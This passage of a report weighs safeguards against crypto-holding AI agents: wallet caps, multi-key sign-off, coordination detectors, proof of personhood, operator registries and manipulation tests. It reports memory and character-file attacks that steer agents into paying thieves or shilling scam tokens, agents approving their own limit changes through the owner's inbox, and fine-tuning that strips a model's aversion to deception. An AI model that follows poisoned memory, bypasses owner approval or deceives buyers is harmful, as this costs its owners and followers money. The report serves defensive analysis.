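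Patlan and colleagues ran more than 500 attack cases on four models from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest model almost never followed malicious instructions hidden in outside data, but about 55% of the attacks on its memory succeeded. Telling the model to ask for confirmation before moving money didn't reliably help, because it treated its own history as trustworthy. Retraining worked much better. After they retrained one small open model on about 5,200 examples, the attacks' success rate on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but operators can't assume they do when a mistake is irreversible.

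Both cases are arguments for limits that the model can't override. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the rest of the agent's software misbehaves.

### What a wallet can refuse

A spending cap is the simplest limit. If a wallet holds W dollars, the cap is C dollars a day, and the operator takes d days to notice a theft, the loss is at most

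min(W, C × d)

With a $5,000 daily cap and an operator who noticed within a day, aixbt would have lost $5,000 instead of $106,200.

A spending cap limits losses only in the assets it covers. Circle lets owners cap each transfer and the daily, weekly and monthly totals, with a default of 100 USDC a month. These caps cover only Circle's dollar and euro stablecoins. A stablecoin cap alone would not have limited the losses of aixbt, which lost ether, or Lobstar Wilde, which gave away a memecoin.

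Owners can also restrict a wallet to a list of approved recipients, which would stop a thief from sending funds to a new address. The list would also stop an agent from paying strangers for errands, so operators who want their agents to do that will not use one. Circle checks only the requests that pass through its own service, so if the agent has already given a smart contract permission to draw on its funds, the contract can keep doing so without any check.

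Human sign-off is more flexible because the agent can act freely within its limits and ask about exceptions. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes two modes for its agent wallet. In "Guard Mode", a transfer that exceeds the daily limit or goes to an unapproved address waits until the owner approves it by phone or email. In "Beast Mode", the owner has to approve only transactions that the software flags as malicious or risky. Owners who supply their own keys can't use either mode.

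Requiring the owner's approval doesn't work if the agent can give that approval itself. Circle emails the owner a code before changing a limit, but Stablecoin Insider points out that the code offers no protection if the agent can read that inbox. This is an easy mistake to make because many agents handle their owner's email. Owners who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

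A wallet can require several keys for larger sums. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives a sample configuration in which any two of three keys can approve a transfer, with limits of $10,000 per transaction and $50,000 a day. Requiring two keys protects the money only if different parties hold them. If one program can use two of the keys, whoever controls that program can pay without anyone else's consent. Some wallets also delay large transfers so that the owner can cancel them, which helps only if the owner is watching.

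The argument for these controls relies more on their design than on measured results, but the design is sound for its purpose because a transfer can't happen unless the wallet signs it, however convincing the story behind it.

### Why a cap does not protect followers

A cap limits what leaves the agent's wallet, but followers spend from their own. Suppose the FROG agent's wallet from the earlier example could pay out nothing. The agent could still praise FROG, wait for followers to raise the price, and sell its tokens. Because a sale brings dollars in, the agent would still make the same extra $66,667.

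The cap does limit what the agent can do with the money afterwards, so it weakens the fourth premise, that money adds to an agent's power. With 100 USDC a month, an agent could pay five people $20 each or rent a little computing power. But an operator who wants the agent to grow can raise the cap.

Some attackers want an agent's audience rather than its funds. Patlan and colleagues mention an attack on agents' character files that made them promote tokens whose creators planned to run off with buyers' money. Such an attack can succeed without any transfer from the agent's wallet, so limits on the wallet would not stop it.

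Wallet controls are most useful for careless operators. Profit-seeking operators also have good reason to use them, since the controls protect their profits, but criminals can bypass them by holding the keys directly.

### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms try to limit what one operator can do with many accounts by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. These checks address the second premise, that automated accounts can reach enough people to matter, and are especially relevant to false consensus.

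Such detectors are hard to test on real campaigns because nobody knows for certain which accounts took part. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by inserting AI-written campaigns about invented events into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only against campaigns with that feature. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, picking out every campaign that repeated its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Against quieter campaigns with vaguer messages, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one campaign channel.

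A platform can catch more of a quiet campaign by lowering its threshold for suspicion, but it will also flag more innocent people. When set to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. Among 10 campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that means 8 correct flags and about 32 false ones.

The errors were also uneven across political communities. The same detector flagged about 30% of channels on alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during a crisis. A platform's choice of detector can therefore affect which political community it silences by mistake.

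Crypto fans are also likely to be wrongly flagged as coordinated. GOAT's holders had a financial reason to repeat the same jokes at the same time, without anyone coordinating them. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis put campaigns on a simulated platform, the channels the detector wrongly flagged included ordinary ones that had picked up a campaign's message, so channels that a campaign had persuaded looked like members of it.

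Small groups are hard to find for a mathematical reason, which Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out. They score each pair of accounts as −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that two independent accounts would act that close together by chance. Independent pairs average zero. One fast test can find a group of k accounts among n if the group's average score is above roughly

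√n / (k − 1)

To be detected among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1.0, equivalent to each pair showing a coincidence with a one-in-seven chance. A group of 20 needs 5.3, equivalent to a chance of about one in 500. Twenty accounts may be enough to promote a tiny token, so detection is weakest in the cases that most strongly support the second premise.

Iannucci and colleagues also applied their method to 26 known operations. Nearly every network contained a cluster of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, whether or not that cluster was the operation. When they combined all types of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts one method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. A dense cluster therefore justifies investigating accounts but not suspending them.

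Detectors also need constant maintenance. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) notes that detectors often fail as bots adopt new personas, and that a detector that learns from its own false alarms may suppress legitimate minority voices.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously, with independent audits, and to stress-test them in simulated networks before elections. The audits would help with false positives. The simulations could be misleading, because every detector failed on Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated platform, where AI also wrote the ordinary posts. By the detector's measure, the ordinary channels there were about 40 times more alike than real ones. The same thing could happen on real platforms as more people write their posts with AI.

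### Proof that a person stands behind an account

A platform could require proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human, instead of judging accounts by their behaviour. The best-known issuer is World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. World scans a person's iris once, and websites can then check that the person is a unique human without learning their name. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports that World has scanned 18 million people.

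World also offers a toolkit, another one named AgentKit, that lets a verified person delegate their credential to AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, World argues this would address what happened on Moltbook, where it says a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular tokens. World stands to gain from this explanation, but it fits the evidence that people were steering many of the bots there.

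If a platform allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted to recommend FROG from twenty accounts would need nineteen other people's credentials. That would make false consensus more expensive to create, though perhaps not by much. Matt Moynahan, who runs GetReal Security, mentions a 19-year-old in Nairobi signing up with World for $40 in tokens. If people would lend their credentials for the same sum, nineteen would cost $760, which is small next to a gain of $66,667. Platforms also couldn't use the credential to check whether a post is true or whether the account owns the token it praises.

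The privacy risk is considerable because people can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password. World says it splits the iris data into encrypted pieces across a network, but regulators in several places, including Spain, Germany, Brazil and Kenya, have banned the company or taken action against it. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people lack formal identity documents, which rules out relying on those instead, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

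Adoption is also limited. In October 2026 World launched a version for banking and finance that connects agents to the people they represent, but Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* notes that none of the named partners was a bank.

### Linking an agent to its operator

A verified link between an agent and its operator identifies the operator, whereas proof of personhood shows only that some person is behind the agent. This addresses the weakness of fraud law against anonymous operators. A platform could check an operator's identity and display it on the agent's profile, so followers would know whom to blame and investigators would know whom to contact. An operator who expects to be found also has more reason to stop an agent from lying, so the link weakens the fifth premise.

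Publishing operators' names would expose people with good reasons to hide them. ZachXBT, the investigator who connected fake war news to token scams, works under a pseudonym, and the people he exposes might retaliate if they knew who he was. A platform could instead keep the operator's name private and release it only under a court order. That would protect most pseudonyms and still help defrauded buyers, but hackers could steal the records and an abusive government could demand them.

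Some developers would rather put agents' identities on a blockchain. According to Xia and colleagues, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, has three registers, which record agents' identities, their reputations and the results of checks on their work. A related proposal, ERC-8126, would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. These registers could help a program decide whether to do business with an unfamiliar one.

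Agent registries protect followers less well. An entry can prove that the same key controls an agent today as last month without identifying who holds the key. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the entry, register a new agent, and use other wallets to give it good reviews. Registration is also voluntary. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for AI or agents were final, and that few of the projects they surveyed explicitly used ERC-8004. Developers sometimes adopt standards before they are final, however.

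### Tests for manipulation before release

Developers can try to weaken the first and fifth premises at the source, by measuring how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so. The safety frameworks that the three leading American developers published in 2025 treated the subject differently:

- **OpenAI** stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.
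- **Google DeepMind** moved the other way in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards.
- **Anthropic** set thresholds for weapons-related knowledge and automated AI research but not for persuasion, which it considered too poorly understood for a firm commitment.

OpenAI's decision can be defended because its framework covers severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that costs its followers $66,667 falls far short of that, as did the whole agent-token boom. The objection is that a company tends to measure what its framework covers, and a risk made up of many small losses can grow without any single case crossing a threshold.

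The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, partly fills the gap. Under it, developers of the most capable models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. All three companies signed it, including OpenAI, whose own framework no longer contains a commitment on manipulation. However, the code focuses on influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so it probably doesn't cover manipulation of a few thousand token buyers.

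Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it. Their experiments therefore used small stakes and also counted manipulative cues, which developers can observe before release. The team also considers tests with simulated users inadequate, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind or behaviour. This makes good tests slow and expensive, and the team's own took nine studies to cover one model.

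Even a good test of a model can't fully test an agent that uses it, because the agent may also have months of stored conversations and a record of which posts led to the most sales. Schroeder and colleagues want a standard persuasion test for every leading model, with published scores. The scores would help a careless operator choose a safer model, but a dishonest operator could use them to find the most persuasive one.

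These tests cannot restrain someone who runs a modified open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can respond to a bad result by retraining the model, blocking certain requests or closing an account. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this, and they can retrain it themselves, as Andy Ayrey did with Llama to make Truth Terminal. Retraining on a few thousand examples made Patlan and colleagues' model far more resistant to attack, and someone with other aims could use the same technique to remove a model's tendency to avoid deception.

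The law offers little help here. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining on a few thousand examples uses a tiny fraction of that. Many operators won't even need to modify a model, because several current models played the seller in the furniture scam with hardly any refusals.

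### Which operators each safeguard binds

The table covers three kinds of operator. Careless operators mean no harm but supervise their agents badly. Profit-seeking operators want followers' money but avoid obvious crimes, while criminal operators are willing to break the law and hide.

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Careless operator | Profit-seeking operator | Criminal operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
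| Spending caps and recipient lists | 4: money adds power | Limit losses from mistakes and theft | Protect the operator's profits, not the followers | Avoids them by holding the keys |
| Several keys, human sign-off and delays | 4: money adds power | Stop bad transfers if someone checks them | Approves whatever pays | Controls every approval |
| Detection of coordination | 2: enough reach | Rarely relevant to a single account | Catches loud networks, and may flag real fans | Misses small or quiet networks |
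| Proof of personhood | 2: enough reach | Easy to comply with | Limits the number of accounts if platforms require it | Rents or steals credentials |
| Verified link to the operator | 5: agents deceive | Gives victims someone to contact | Strong deterrent to lying | Uses a false name or a front man |
| Public agent registers | 5: agents deceive | Help others check the agent's record | Can start again with a new entry | Stays out or fakes a reputation |
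| Tests before release | 1: AI text gets people to act; 5: agents deceive | Make a safer model easier to choose | Can choose a more compliant model | Can modify an open-weight model |
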